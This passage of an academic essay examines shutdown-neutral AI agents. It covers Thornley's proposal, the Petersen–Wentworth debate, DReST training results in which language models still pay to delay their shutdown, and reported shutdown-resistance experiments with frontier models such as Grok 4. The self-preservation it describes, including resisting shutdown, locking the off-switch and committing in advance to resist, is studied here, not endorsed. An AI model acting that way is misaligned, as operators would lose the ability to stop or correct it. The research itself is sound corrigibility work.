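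Thornley gives several reasons to think this won't matter much in practice. One is that surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. He expects this evidence to outweigh the evidence of power, since agents will probably be less sure about what people will allow than about their own abilities. This is plausible, though it depends on the agent and on what it already knows.

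He also argues that the agent will make only a feeble attempt. If surviving after a serious effort to resist is a sign of power, surviving after a token effort is a stronger one. In his example, the token effort raises the chance of the long life only from 0.1 to 0.1001, but the agent expects 11 paperclips if it survives. Neutrality requires it to choose the token effort over the serious one. On equal scales, the token effort scores 11 against 4 for Allow, so the agent still tries to resist every time, but its attempts hardly ever change the result.

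This reply has some merit, because survival is stronger evidence of an agent's power when it was unlikely. An agent learns very little from an attempt that would succeed for almost any agent. But the reply doesn't cover an agent with a method that takes few resources, works quite often and still counts as good evidence, and neutrality doesn't penalise a method for being effective.

Thornley adds that the evidence will matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is, while the loss from resisting will remain. People can increase this loss, but a small increase, such as a weak aversion to resisting, isn't enough in this example. A loss in the first step lowers the score for resisting at both lengths, so the loss from the serious attempt would have to grow by more than three paperclips before Resist scored below Allow.

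A similar problem arises when the agent can arrange its resistance in advance. Thornley describes an agent that is about to learn whether it has a chance to earn $3. If the news is bad, it will earn nothing more but will run for three steps. If the news is good, people will probably shut it down after two steps, before it can collect the money. Before it learns the news, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown for it only if the news is good. The robot leaves the agent's expected earnings at $2 if it runs for two steps, but raises them from $2.50 to about $3.33 if it runs for three, because a three-step life is then more likely to be one in which the news was good. If the robot costs nothing, Neutrality requires the agent to build it.

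Thornley calls this a downside but doubts it will cause serious trouble. If the robot costs $1, building it leaves the agent with less money at both lengths, so the agent won't build it. If it costs less than about 42 cents, however, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ on equal scales will build it. Thornley thinks the cheapest way to build such a robot will usually be to build it openly, which gives people time to notice and shut the agent down. He also thinks that an agent able to make cheap commitments of this kind would mostly commit to shutting itself down after all but the best news, which is fairly benign.

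### Agents that only roughly meet the conditions

The theorem applies to agents that meet its conditions exactly, and training is unlikely to produce one. How much an imperfect agent resists shutdown depends on the kind of imperfection.

Suppose that an agent is mostly neutral but still cares slightly about how likely it is to survive. We can model this by giving each option the score

(1 − ε) × (average of its totals at each length) + ε × (its expected total)

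where ε is 0 for a neutral agent and 1 for an ordinary maximiser. In the paperclip example, let *V* be the number of paperclips that the agent can make in the second step, and let *d* be the cost of resisting in the first. Resisting raises the probability of the long life by 0.8. A little algebra shows that the agent allows shutdown only if

*d* > 0.8 × ε × *V*

With ε = 0.01 and *V* = 2, the agent won't resist shutdown if resisting means giving up more than 0.016 paperclips. In Thornley's example it means giving up one, which leaves a wide margin. If the agent could make 1,000 paperclips in the second step, it would have to lose more than eight by resisting. Any loss would deter a perfectly neutral agent, whatever the stakes, but the loss needed to deter an almost neutral one grows with what it could gain by surviving. The agents we most want to be able to shut down are likely to have the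 most to gain.

Another agent might have exactly the right preferences but choose noisily. As in the case of the wire, an agent trained with an entropy bonus could resist nearly half the time if resisting left it only slightly worse off. Thornley relies on the resources that resisting would use up, but losing them may often matter this little compared with the agent's other concerns.

The agent may find it hardest to learn when to stop choosing at random. Training with DReST teaches an agent to choose each length about half the time when it knows which length will follow. The theorem requires the agent never to resist once there is any chance that each option leads to the other length. But a neural network's action probabilities usually change smoothly with its inputs. If such an agent resists half the time when it is certain of the lengths, it will probably resist nearly half the time when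 it is 99.9999% certain. Its probability of resisting would have to fall from one half to almost nothing somewhere between that level of certainty and the levels it meets in real use, and neither POST nor Neutrality determines where.

Designers could try to teach this directly. In his earlier essay, Thornley proposed giving agents lower reward for spending resources to shift probability between shutdown times, then testing them in situations they had not seen in training. Such tests could show how often a trained agent spends resources to delay its shutdown, and how that depends on how much it must spend and what it stands to gain. The agent would also have to keep its incomplete preferences after training, which he thinks it can do by making plans and sticking to them.

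## Choosing a plan at random and then keeping to it

An agent with preferential gaps can end up worse off after a series of choices even if it doesn't mind making each one individually. Take the customer who has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. They have the mint with chips, and the seller offers to swap it for pistachio, then to swap the pistachio for plain mint. Since they have no preference about either swap, they may accept both and end up with plain mint when they could have kept the mint with chips. If they toss a coin for each offer, this happens one time in four.

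Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. This one can't work on an indifferent customer, because they can't have this pattern of preferences. But a POST-agent could swap a long life with two paperclips for a short life with one, and then swap that for a long life with one.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson uses pumps like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Some people working on AI safety predict from such arguments that advanced agents *will* have complete preferences, because they will notice the danger and fill in their gaps. That would undo Thornley's proposal, since a POST-agent can fill in its gaps only by ranking lives of different lengths. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley objects that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false of the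 agents we build.

### Resolute choice

One way to avoid the pump is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Before the first offer, the customer has three plans: keep the mint with chips, swap it for pistachio and stop, or make both swaps. The last plan leads to plain mint, which is worse than the mint with chips, so the customer rules it out. They may then pick one of the other two at random. If they pick the pistachio, they refuse the second swap because it wasn't in the plan.

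Some philosophers think resolute choice is irrational, because what you choose now shouldn't depend on options you have already given up. Thornley replies that it doesn't matter whether it is irrational in this sense, so long as developers can train agents to do it. An agent can clearly make a plan and stick to it, so money pumps alone don't give it a reason to complete its preferences.

### Petersen's rule

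The economic theorist Sami Petersen worked out a rule of this kind in detail. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, had argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to pursue dominated strategies, which are plans the agent itself ranks below another plan available to it. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen set out to show that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such strategies.

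His starting point is Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent eliminates every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's rule for a series of choices is Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM. It permits a plan at a given point if

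1. the plan survives Strong Maximality among the plans still available;
2. no other plan that survives was more choiceworthy earlier on.

Once the customer has swapped the mint with chips for pistachio, the remaining options are pistachio and plain mint. Both pass the first test, because the customer has no preference between them. Only pistachio passes the second, because the mint with chips ruled out plain mint at the outset.

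A resolute agent may have to take a step that it would now rather not take. DSM never requires this, since the agent uses the second test only to choose among plans that have passed the first. The agent can reconsider at every step and still avoid the pump.

Petersen proves that if an agent follows DSM and knows what its choices lead to, it never ends up with an outcome it ranks below another that was available at the start. He extends the result to uncertain outcomes, first assuming that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He then drops that assumption for agents that reason backwards from the end of the decision problem. The agent's preferences can be incomplete, but they must stay stable over time and must not contain a cycle in which at least one preference is strict.

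### Trammelling

An agent might avoid dominated outcomes and still lose the benefit of the gaps in its preferences. Over enough choices, an agent that follows Petersen's rule might come to behave just like one with complete preferences, a worry he calls trammelling.

Petersen begins his answer with Bradley's distinction between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent actually makes. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But the water was just as permissible when it set off, so Petersen doesn't count this as trammelling. He offers this as a conceptual argument, not a proof.

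He does have proofs for agents that don't foresee all their choices, and trammelling can occur in those cases. Suppose the customer gave up the mint with chips without knowing that anyone would later offer plain mint. If they apply the rule to the whole series of choices, they will now keep the pistachio every time, even though they have no preference between pistachio and plain mint.

But this has a limit. Petersen sorts outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they are in the same class. If no chance events intervene and comparability is transitive, the agent's choice always stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For a POST-agent that can compare all lives of the same length, each length is a class, so the choice between the best short life and the best long life stays open however many choices the agent has made.

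This protects the incompleteness of the agent's preferences, as Petersen intended, but it doesn't protect the off-switch. If the best long life involves disabling the switch, and the agent is certain how long each life will be, the same result implies that the rule never excludes disabling it.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth replied to Petersen in the comments on the post that for the shutdown problem we should care about what the agent actually does, and that the difference between permitted and mandatory plans doesn't help. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the permitted plans when people turn it on, and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. He thinks the agent hasn't avoided trammelling, because all of it happened at the first step, even though we may not know in advance which plan the agent will pick.

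He then applied this to the button. Suppose one permitted plan leads to a press and another does not. The agent picks one of them and makes sure it succeeds, so in some runs it will keep the button from being pressed and, in Wentworth's words, "actively prevents operators from changing it". The agent can therefore resist shutdown in a particular run even if the set of permitted plans is neutral about shutdown.

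For example, suppose an agent will run for up to ten days and makes one paperclip a day. On the first morning it has to install one of two versions of its control software, Open or Locked, which take equally long to install. The shutdown button nearly always works with Open. Locked makes the button nearly always fail, and also rejects any later attempts to replace the software. Neither version is perfectly reliable, so the agent might run for any number of days from one to ten with either.

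A five-day life yields five paperclips whichever version the agent installs, and the choice of version makes no difference to the number of paperclips at any other length either. Neutrality (the condition that the agent never gives up anything to shift probability between lengths) therefore permits both plans, and we can suppose that the agent picks one at random with equal probability.

| | Open | Locked |
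|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent draws the plan | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Paperclips in a life of *n* days | *n* | *n* |
| Chance that a press on the first evening works | 99% | 1% |

Across many runs, a press on the first evening works half the time. Within a single run, the chance after the first morning is either 99% or, if the run is Locked, 1%. The agent has a mixed policy, like the agent that tosses its coin only on the first day. Ignoring the small chance that a press works in a Locked run, operators will fail to stop the agent in half of all runs, however often they press.

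An observer who saw only a Locked run would have trouble telling this agent from one that wants to survive. The observer could detect its neutrality only by restarting it several times and seeing it install Open in some runs.

### Trading between short and long lives

Wentworth's second worry doesn't depend on a random draw. He pictures an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of two subagents. One cares about how well things go if people press the button, and the other about how well things go if they don't. The two could agree at the outset to cause the button to be pressed when being shut down is relatively good for the agent's goals, and to prevent it from being pressed when carrying on is relatively good.

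To see what an agent could gain from such a bargain, suppose it will get one of two jobs, with equal probability. The first yields 1 paperclip if people shut the agent down early and 10 if they don't. The second yields 10 if they shut it down early and 1 if they don't. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, people will press it half the time in either job, so the agent can expect 5.5 paperclips in a short life and 5.5 in a long one. If it plans to prevent the press in the first job and cause it in the second, it can expect 10 in a life of either length. The overall chance of a press is still one half, but the agent now decides which job it happens in.

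Neutrality requires the agent to choose the plan to interfere, because that plan is better at both lengths. It would still require this if interfering reduced the number of paperclips by 4 in each job, since 6 is more than 5.5.

The agent's next move depends on whether it sticks to its plan. Suppose it gets the first job, and that each act of interference leaves it with 4 fewer paperclips and a small chance that the button works anyway. A neutral agent that reconsidered at this point would drop the plan, because leaving the button alone gives it 4 more paperclips in both the short life and the long life. A resolute agent would carry on and prevent the press. Thornley gives a similar example, in which an agent builds a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. A resolute agent doesn't need the robot. Thornley relies on the agent's ability to stick to a plan to protect it from money pumps, but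 the same ability lets it commit to resisting shutdown.

Developers might avoid this by training a more limited kind of resolve, in which the agent uses its past options only to turn down dominated outcomes and otherwise reconsiders freely. DSM is close to this kind of resolve, because any plan the agent now ranks below another fails the first test.

Petersen answered that his results don't rely on subagents, and that a single agent with gaps isn't the same as a committee. He asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, not just the negotiating subagents, would strictly prefer to following DSM. Wentworth thought a single agent would make the same commitments as the committee, but said he had never worked through the mathematics. The two-job example includes a commitment that a neutral agent strictly prefers at the outset, but it doesn't refute Petersen's theorems, because they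 don't assume Neutrality.

### What Petersen's reply settles

Petersen has responded to the charge that the trammelling has all happened at the first step. By trammelling he means that repeated choices shrink the set of permitted options, and picking a plan doesn't shrink that set. An agent that took pistachio over mint with chips today might take the mint tomorrow, so it would be a mistake to say it prefers pistachio.

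He is right, and it matters for prediction, because an indifferent agent would always take the pistachio once someone improved it, while an agent with a gap won't always do so. But one commenter pointed out that you can always explain a decision afterwards as that of an agent with complete preferences. In a Locked run, the operators face an agent that has already made its draw, and it doesn't help them that it might have installed Open instead.

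Petersen accepted the safety part of the objection. He agreed that having several permitted plans isn't enough to make an agent allow shutdown, and said that the rest of Thornley's conditions have to ensure that it won't interfere with the button. He wants several permitted plans because an agent with only one would object to any shift of probability away from that plan, and so would have a motive to control the button.

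In the software example, those other conditions help if Locked uses up resources. Suppose that running it takes half a paperclip's worth of computing power on the first day. Open is then better at every length, and a neutral agent always installs it. So whether the agent might draw a plan that blocks the button depends, as before, on whether resisting is costly (the condition called ReSIC). To judge this, the agent has to compare whole plans, including whatever resources it would use to defend the lock later.

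DSM also has an advantage over resolute choice if the lock's drawback comes as a surprise. Suppose that on the second day the operators find a way to make the lock slow down the agent's work, and the agent can still remove it. A neutral agent that reconsiders would now remove the lock. A strictly resolute agent would leave it in place, unless its original plan covered this case.

It is unclear whether an agent can satisfy both DSM and Thornley's conditions. Petersen said in the discussion that he had not yet formally described one that does. His results under uncertainty apply to an agent that has a set of utility functions and prefers one plan to another only if all of them agree. A neutral agent doesn't compare lotteries this way, as the earlier example of the agent with two rankings shows. The proofs therefore don't show that a neutral agent can follow DSM and still avoid dominated outcomes.

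An agent that settles open choices by staying as close as possible to its current state could also resist shutdown. Another participant in the discussion noted that if the button starts unpressed, this agent would steer towards the best outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and would prevent a press if necessary. It would be more predictable than an agent that picks its plan at random, but it would block the button in every run instead of half of them.

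## What trained agents do

Thornley's argument requires that an agent that has learned to choose at random between lives of known length also stop giving something up to change the odds when the lengths are uncertain. Researchers have trained simple agents and small language models with DReST. The training produces the random choice fairly reliably, but so far it has only made the agents give something up to change the odds less often.

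### A single maze

In the maze described earlier, Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default agents" with a reward equal to the value of the coins they collected. They used tabular REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method that stores a separate set of action probabilities for each observation the agent can have. Every agent started out equally likely to move in each direction and trained for 131,072 runs. For the DReST agents, these runs were grouped into 2,048 meta-episodes of 64.

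| | USEFULNESS | NEUTRALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Default agents | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST agents | 0.900 | 0.995 |

A NEUTRALITY of 0.199 corresponds to a 97:3 split between the two lengths, and 0.995 to a split of about 54:46. The default agents nearly always pressed the button and then collected the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and typically collected the best coin for the length they had chosen.

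Designers may not be able to scale the rewards so that the best result counts as 1 at every length. To test this case, Thornley and colleagues left out the scaling in another maze and varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as the coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time, so an agent may still strongly favour one length near the edges of this wide range.

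These agents had exact information about how long each run would last, and their tables were useless in any other maze. The experiment shows that DReST can train an agent to choose between run lengths with nearly even odds, but it doesn't show whether such an agent would refuse to give something up for a longer run.

### Mazes the agents had not seen

Cullen and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one maze to another. They trained the networks with two common methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), in which a "critic" learns to predict the agent's reward. It wasn't obvious that these methods would work with DReST, because the reward for a run depends on the lengths of earlier runs. The agent can't observe those lengths, so the critic's predictions might never settle.

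Cullen and colleagues trained the agents on 976 mazes for 100 million steps, then tested them on 200 new ones. They split the designs into training and test sets before adding rotated and mirrored copies, so no test maze was a copy of a training maze.

| | USEFULNESS in new mazes | NEUTRALITY in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
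| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were also more USEFUL than the default agents in the new mazes, though less so in the training mazes. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that choosing at random stops an agent from fitting its behaviour too closely to the training mazes.

Quite different agents could have an average NEUTRALITY of about 0.75. One agent might split its choices 79:21 in every maze. Another might split them evenly in three-quarters of the mazes and always choose the same length in the rest. By Thornley's definition, the second agent has a preference about the length of its life in a quarter of the mazes, which the average would not show.

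### Paying to influence shutdown

In the most relevant experiment, Cullen and colleagues test whether language models will accept a lower score to change when they are shut down. The newest version of their paper, revised on 7 October 2026, covers four models: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained each model on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as analysing a dataset for an economist. A typical prompt offers an earlier and a later shutdown time, with a better and a worse piece of work available at each. DReST rewards the model for avoiding the worse work and choosing evenly between the two times. For comparison, they trained "default" copies of each model with a reward proportional to the score.

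On kinds of task not in the training set, the DReST models almost always chose the better work. Their NEUTRALITY was between 0.65 and 0.88, while no default model averaged above 0.06. Cullen and colleagues estimated NEUTRALITY from only eight answers per prompt, so even a fair coin would score about 0.90.

All the shutdown times in these prompts were certain. In a further 500 prompts, the times were uncertain and the model could give something up to change the odds. In one, the model had to summarise a legal case, and it could use some of its time to write a "runtime-management script" that made a later shutdown more likely.

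| | Score if shut down after 60,000 steps | Score if shut down after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 3 (probability 0.65) | 9 (probability 0.35) | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 1 (probability 0.25) | 7 (probability 0.75) | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score would write the script, but a neutral agent would not, because the script lowers its score by two points whenever shutdown occurs. The two aims conflict in this way in all 500 prompts.

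Cullen and colleagues noticed that DReST had the largest effect when the model had little to gain from influencing shutdown, so they added a test of 300 prompts in which influencing shutdown raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose to influence shutdown.

| Model | Main test, default | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, default | Low-gain test, DReST |
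|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

A neutral agent would score zero in every column. DReST moved all four models' scores towards zero. This gives some support to Thornley's prediction, since the training prompts never offered a way to give something up for better odds. But on the main test, every model still gave something up to influence shutdown in at least about two-thirds of its answers.

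The almost neutral agent described earlier gives a weight of ε to its expected total and the rest to the average of its totals at each length. In the legal example, writing the script lowers that average from 6 to 4 and raises the expected total by 0.4, so the agent would write it only if ε were above about 0.83. A model that usually accepts this kind of loss on similar prompts is much closer to an ordinary maximiser than to a neutral agent.

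The training also works less well when the model has more to gain, which is a bad sign because real agents may stand to gain far more than a fraction of a point from running longer.

### Is it just noise?

DReST rewards a model for choosing at random, so it might simply make all the model's answers more random. That alone would lower how often a model influences shutdown, if the rate started near 100%. In the first version of the study, from April 2026, Cullen and colleagues gave the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, a chance to influence a human overseer. Default copies did so on 91% of 100 prompts and DReST copies on 47%, about the rate a coin toss would give.

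The newest version has better evidence on this point. Added randomness would pull a rate towards 50% but not past it, so it alone would not explain Qwen3-14B's fall to 44.6% on the low-gain test. Granite 4.2 8B also fell below 50%, but only slightly, and its rate varied considerably between training runs. The other two models stayed above 70%, so their rates don't rule out added randomness.

The control tests cover all four models. In one, influencing shutdown improves the score at one or both shutdown times and lowers it at neither. The DReST models took this option in 95% to 100% of answers. Cullen and colleagues calculate that a general increase in randomness would have changed the results much more. They also raised the temperature of the untrained Qwen3-14B, which makes a model more likely to pick less likely words. Its choices about shutdown hardly changed until its answers started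 to become unreadable. So DReST seems to teach the models something about shutdown in particular.

DReST training also seems to add a little noise. Another control makes influencing shutdown worse at both times and on average, so neither a neutral agent nor an ordinary maximiser would choose it. The DReST models still chose it in 3% to 8% of answers, compared with 2% to 6% for the default models. Even with no tie between the options and a strict incentive to leave shutdown alone, the rate didn't fall to zero.

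When the models did pay, they nearly always paid to run for longer. In a control where paying would make an earlier shutdown more likely, the DReST models agreed to pay in at most 2.4% of answers. A neutral agent would refuse to pay for either an earlier or a later shutdown. The models' answers are consistent with still favouring a higher expected score, since running for longer raises it.

### The average answer and the likeliest answer

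An earlier version of the study reported more impressive results for two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Instead of sampling answers, Cullen and colleagues read off the probability each model gave to each option. This let them report both the average probability of influencing shutdown and the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer.

| | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing is likeliest |
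|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before DReST | 0.620 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-8B, after DReST | 0.297 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before DReST | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after DReST | 0.227 | 0.000 |

The newest version does not confirm these figures. Cullen and colleagues found that some of their earlier language-model results were partly due to the order of the options. For example, if the option to leave shutdown alone always came first, a model that had learned to favour the first option would look more neutral than it was. They reran the experiments with mostly larger models, put the options in random order and had the models reason briefly before answering. The older figures are therefore a poor guide to how well DReST works, but they do show how much the two measures can differ.

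After DReST training, influencing shutdown was almost never Qwen3-8B's most likely answer, but the model would still have chosen it about three times in ten if an operator had sampled its answers. It behaved much like a model that gives influencing shutdown a probability of 0.3 on every prompt. A model that was certain to influence shutdown on 30% of prompts and certain not to on the rest would have the same average probability, but influencing shutdown would be its most likely answer on 30% of prompts.

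A model that chooses between two options 70:30 has no preference between them under the definition Thornley uses. Neutrality requires a preference here, because the agent must reliably refuse to give anything up. The average shows that the model didn't meet this condition, even though its likeliest-answer measure fell from 0.594 to 0.006, which looks like near-perfect neutrality.

The earlier version also tested cases where influencing shutdown doesn't lower the agent's score, so Neutrality permits either choice. Cullen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B came close to indifference in these cases. If that result still holds after the correction, it is a real example of the ties discussed earlier. The Llama model instead tended to avoid influencing shutdown, even when doing so improved its score at both times. That behaviour is safer but differs from what the theory predicts.

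### Always taking the likeliest answer

An operator could instead always use the model's most likely answer rather than sampling. Qwen3-8B would then influence shutdown on 0.6% of the test prompts, compared with about 30% of answers when sampling. Over ten prompts drawn independently from the test, the chance that it influences shutdown at least once would fall from 97% to about 6%.

Always taking the likelier decision works only if that decision is the safe one. In the newest results, Gemma 4 12B influenced shutdown in 93.4% of its answers on the main test. On any prompt where influencing shutdown isn't the likelier decision, Gemma does it at most half the time, so an average of 93.4% means it must be the likelier decision on at least about 87% of the prompts. Always taking the likelier decision would make Gemma more predictable but not safe.

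If an agent always gives its most likely answer, it will be unsafe every time on any prompt where that answer is unsafe, even if such prompts are rare. Qwen3-8B would influence shutdown every time on three of the 500 prompts (0.6%), instead of perhaps six times in ten when it samples its answers.

The most likely decision is also harder to find when a model reasons before deciding. Taking the most probable token at each step produces a single line of reasoning, and its conclusion may not be the one the model reaches most often. To find that, an operator would have to sample many answers and see which decision is most common.

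An agent that acts over many steps has the same problem with its actions. Suppose that an agent has a 60% chance of opening the file that controls its shutdown time, perhaps to check how long it has left. It can change the time only if it opens the file, and it then has a 60% chance of delaying its shutdown. An agent that samples its actions will delay its shutdown in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs and comply in the other 64%. An agent that takes the most likely action at each step will open the file and delay its shutdown in every run.

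The prompts in these experiments list the options and ask for one decision. A real agent may instead resist through a series of actions that no one has labelled as resistance, and we can't predict where such a series will lead from the agent's most likely answer to a single question about shutdown.

### How often other models resist

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models in an environment with a shutdown mechanism they could subvert. None of the models had been through DReST training. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the model solves a list of maths problems and runs a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learns that running the command again will start a script that shuts it down. The model counts as resisting if it still answers later problems.

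According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task reduced its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

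Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about what they should do. In a follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they tested three leading models with clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the prompt included instructions for allowing the shutdown, which were to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when the prompt included the reason for the shutdown: people were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model trying to preserve itself would have had more reason to resist after learning this.

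Compliance in these experiments is best described as a rate, since Grok 4 sometimes resisted and sometimes complied under the same instruction. But the rates don't show that the models were choosing between options they considered equally good. The models had to finish a set of problems and also allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. A model's reasoning varies between trials, so it may decide that the task matters more in one trial and that the shutdown matters more in another, with a definite reason each time. Random sampling can also produce occasional resistance when a model doesn't consider the options equally good.

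The results also don't rule out ties. A clearer instruction would reduce resistance whether it broke a tie or resolved a confusion, so the fall in resistance fits both explanations. The reasons that models give don't settle the matter either. When Biyani and colleagues classified the non-compliant responses in one of their sets of coding tasks, 52% contained no reason.

Biyani and colleagues also found that how often a model fails to comply depends heavily on whether it can tell who is asking. When models could not check that a request came from the trusted operator, Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate on one benchmark rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Some of this may be sensible caution. When the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown requests in the files and data that models read during their work, Fable 5 stopped for one of 32 and Qwen for none.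 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had complied with 96% of the benchmark's genuine requests when it could not verify them, stopped for 26 of the 32 unauthorised ones.

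## From expected values to bounds on the probability of harm

Rates like these describe what models did in particular tests. An operator about to deploy an agent wants a bound on what it will do next, but not every result about an agent provides one.

Let *C* be the harm the agent does in one run, by the operators' measure. A run might be a whole task or a single response to a shutdown request. The table orders five kinds of statement from weakest to strongest, with example figures.

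| Statement | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal expected utility | EU(Resist) = EU(Allow) | Resisting in every run |
| A limit on expected harm | E[*C*] ≤ 0.1 | A harm of 1 in a tenth of runs, or of 100 in one run in a thousand |
| A limit on the probability of harm in one run | P(*C* ≥ 1) ≤ 0.001 | Near-certain harm somewhere in 10,000 independent runs |
| A limit on the probability of harm over all runs | P(*C* ≥ 1 in any run) ≤ 0.001 | A one in a thousand chance that harm ever happens |
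| Harm with probability zero | P(*C* > 0) = 0 | No harm, if the model of the agent is right |

A high-probability bound is a statement that harmful behaviour occurs with at most a stated probability, over a stated set of runs and sources of chance. Both probability limits in the table are high-probability bounds.

Equal expected utility doesn't limit the probability of harm, as the tie at *c* = 10 in the Allow/Resist example showed. Safe conduct doesn't require equal expected utility either, since a robot that can't reach its off-switch will never disable it, however much it would gain by doing so.

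### When expected harm limits the probability of harm

A limit on expected harm is a limit on probability if harm is all or nothing. Score a run 1 if the agent resists and 0 if it doesn't. Then

E[*C*] = 1 × P(resists) + 0 × P(doesn't resist) = P(resists)

so an expected harm of at most 0.001 means that the agent resists at most one time in a thousand.

If harm comes in degrees, the link is looser. Suppose that *C* is never negative. Runs with a harm of at least *c* contribute at least *c* × P(*C* ≥ *c*) to the average, and the other runs can't bring it down. This gives Markov's inequality:

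P(*C* ≥ *c*) ≤ E[*C*]/*c*

A limit on expected harm doesn't distinguish an agent that does a harm of 0.1 in every run from one that does a harm of 1 in a tenth of its runs and none in the rest. Both have an expected harm of 0.1, so Markov's inequality implies for both that a harm of 1 or more happens in at most 10% of runs. The true figure is 0% for the first agent and 10% for the second. Operators who can tolerate small harms but not large ones would much prefer the first agent.

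The inequality is more useful for very large harms. If expected harm is 0.1, the probability of a harm of 1,000 or more is at most 1 in 10,000. But the bound depends on how the designers score harm. If they give a permanently disabled off-switch a score of 10, the bound on its probability is 1%. If they give it a score of 10,000, the bound is 0.001%, but they must then show that expected harm stays below 0.1 with the higher score.

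Markov's inequality also fails if benefits can offset harms, as they can in the *Human Control* test of expected utility to humans. An agent can then resist more often and still pass if it is more useful when it complies. If resistance is worth −50, as in the earlier example, but compliance is worth 1,000 instead of 1, an agent can resist 95% of the time and still pass.

Conversely, a bound on the probability of harm doesn't bound expected harm unless harm has a maximum. An agent that causes 1,000,000 units of harm in one run out of 1,000, and none in the rest, satisfies P(*C* ≥ 1) ≤ 0.001, but its expected harm is 1,000 units per run.

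### How a limit on expected harm leads to random choice

An agent may choose at random because its options are tied or because it is rewarded for randomness. A limit on expected harm can also make randomising the best policy, even if the agent strictly prefers the harmful option.

Engineers often state safety requirements as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost below some limit. Suppose that a safe policy has reward 1 and cost 0, an unsafe policy has reward 2 and cost 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. An agent that follows the unsafe policy with probability *p* has

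expected reward = 1 + *p*

expected cost = *p*

The agent does best with *p* = 0.1, the largest value the limit allows. It is then unsafe in a tenth of its runs and earns 1.1 on average. An agent that had to be deterministic would follow the safe policy and earn 1.

Many algorithms enforce such a limit by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each unit of cost. The agent is always unsafe if the penalty is below 1 and always safe if it is above 1. At exactly 1, both policies are worth 1 to the agent, so it faces the same kind of tie as in an indifference scheme. It could then be unsafe in every run and still maximise its reward minus the penalty, so the algorithm needs some other way to hold *p* at 0.1.

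The example is typical. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) credits Feinberg and Rothblum with showing that, in a class of these problems with *W* limits, the agent has an optimal policy that draws one of *W* + 1 deterministic policies at the start. Each of these policies differs from the next in exactly one state. For agents that instead draw an action at each step, *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses results from a 1999 book by Altman to show that some optimal policy needs no more random actions than there are limits.

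If the agent in the example draws only once for its whole deployment, there is a 10% chance that it will be unsafe in every run, although the expected cost per run is still 0.1.

A limit on the average over situations also lets the agent concentrate its harmful behaviour where it gains most. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of shutdown request. The agent gains 5 by resisting one kind and 1 by resisting any other, and it may resist at most 10% of requests overall. Its best policy is to always resist the first kind and never resist the others. This policy is deterministic, so if resistance always works, an operator who sends the first kind of request can never stop the agent.

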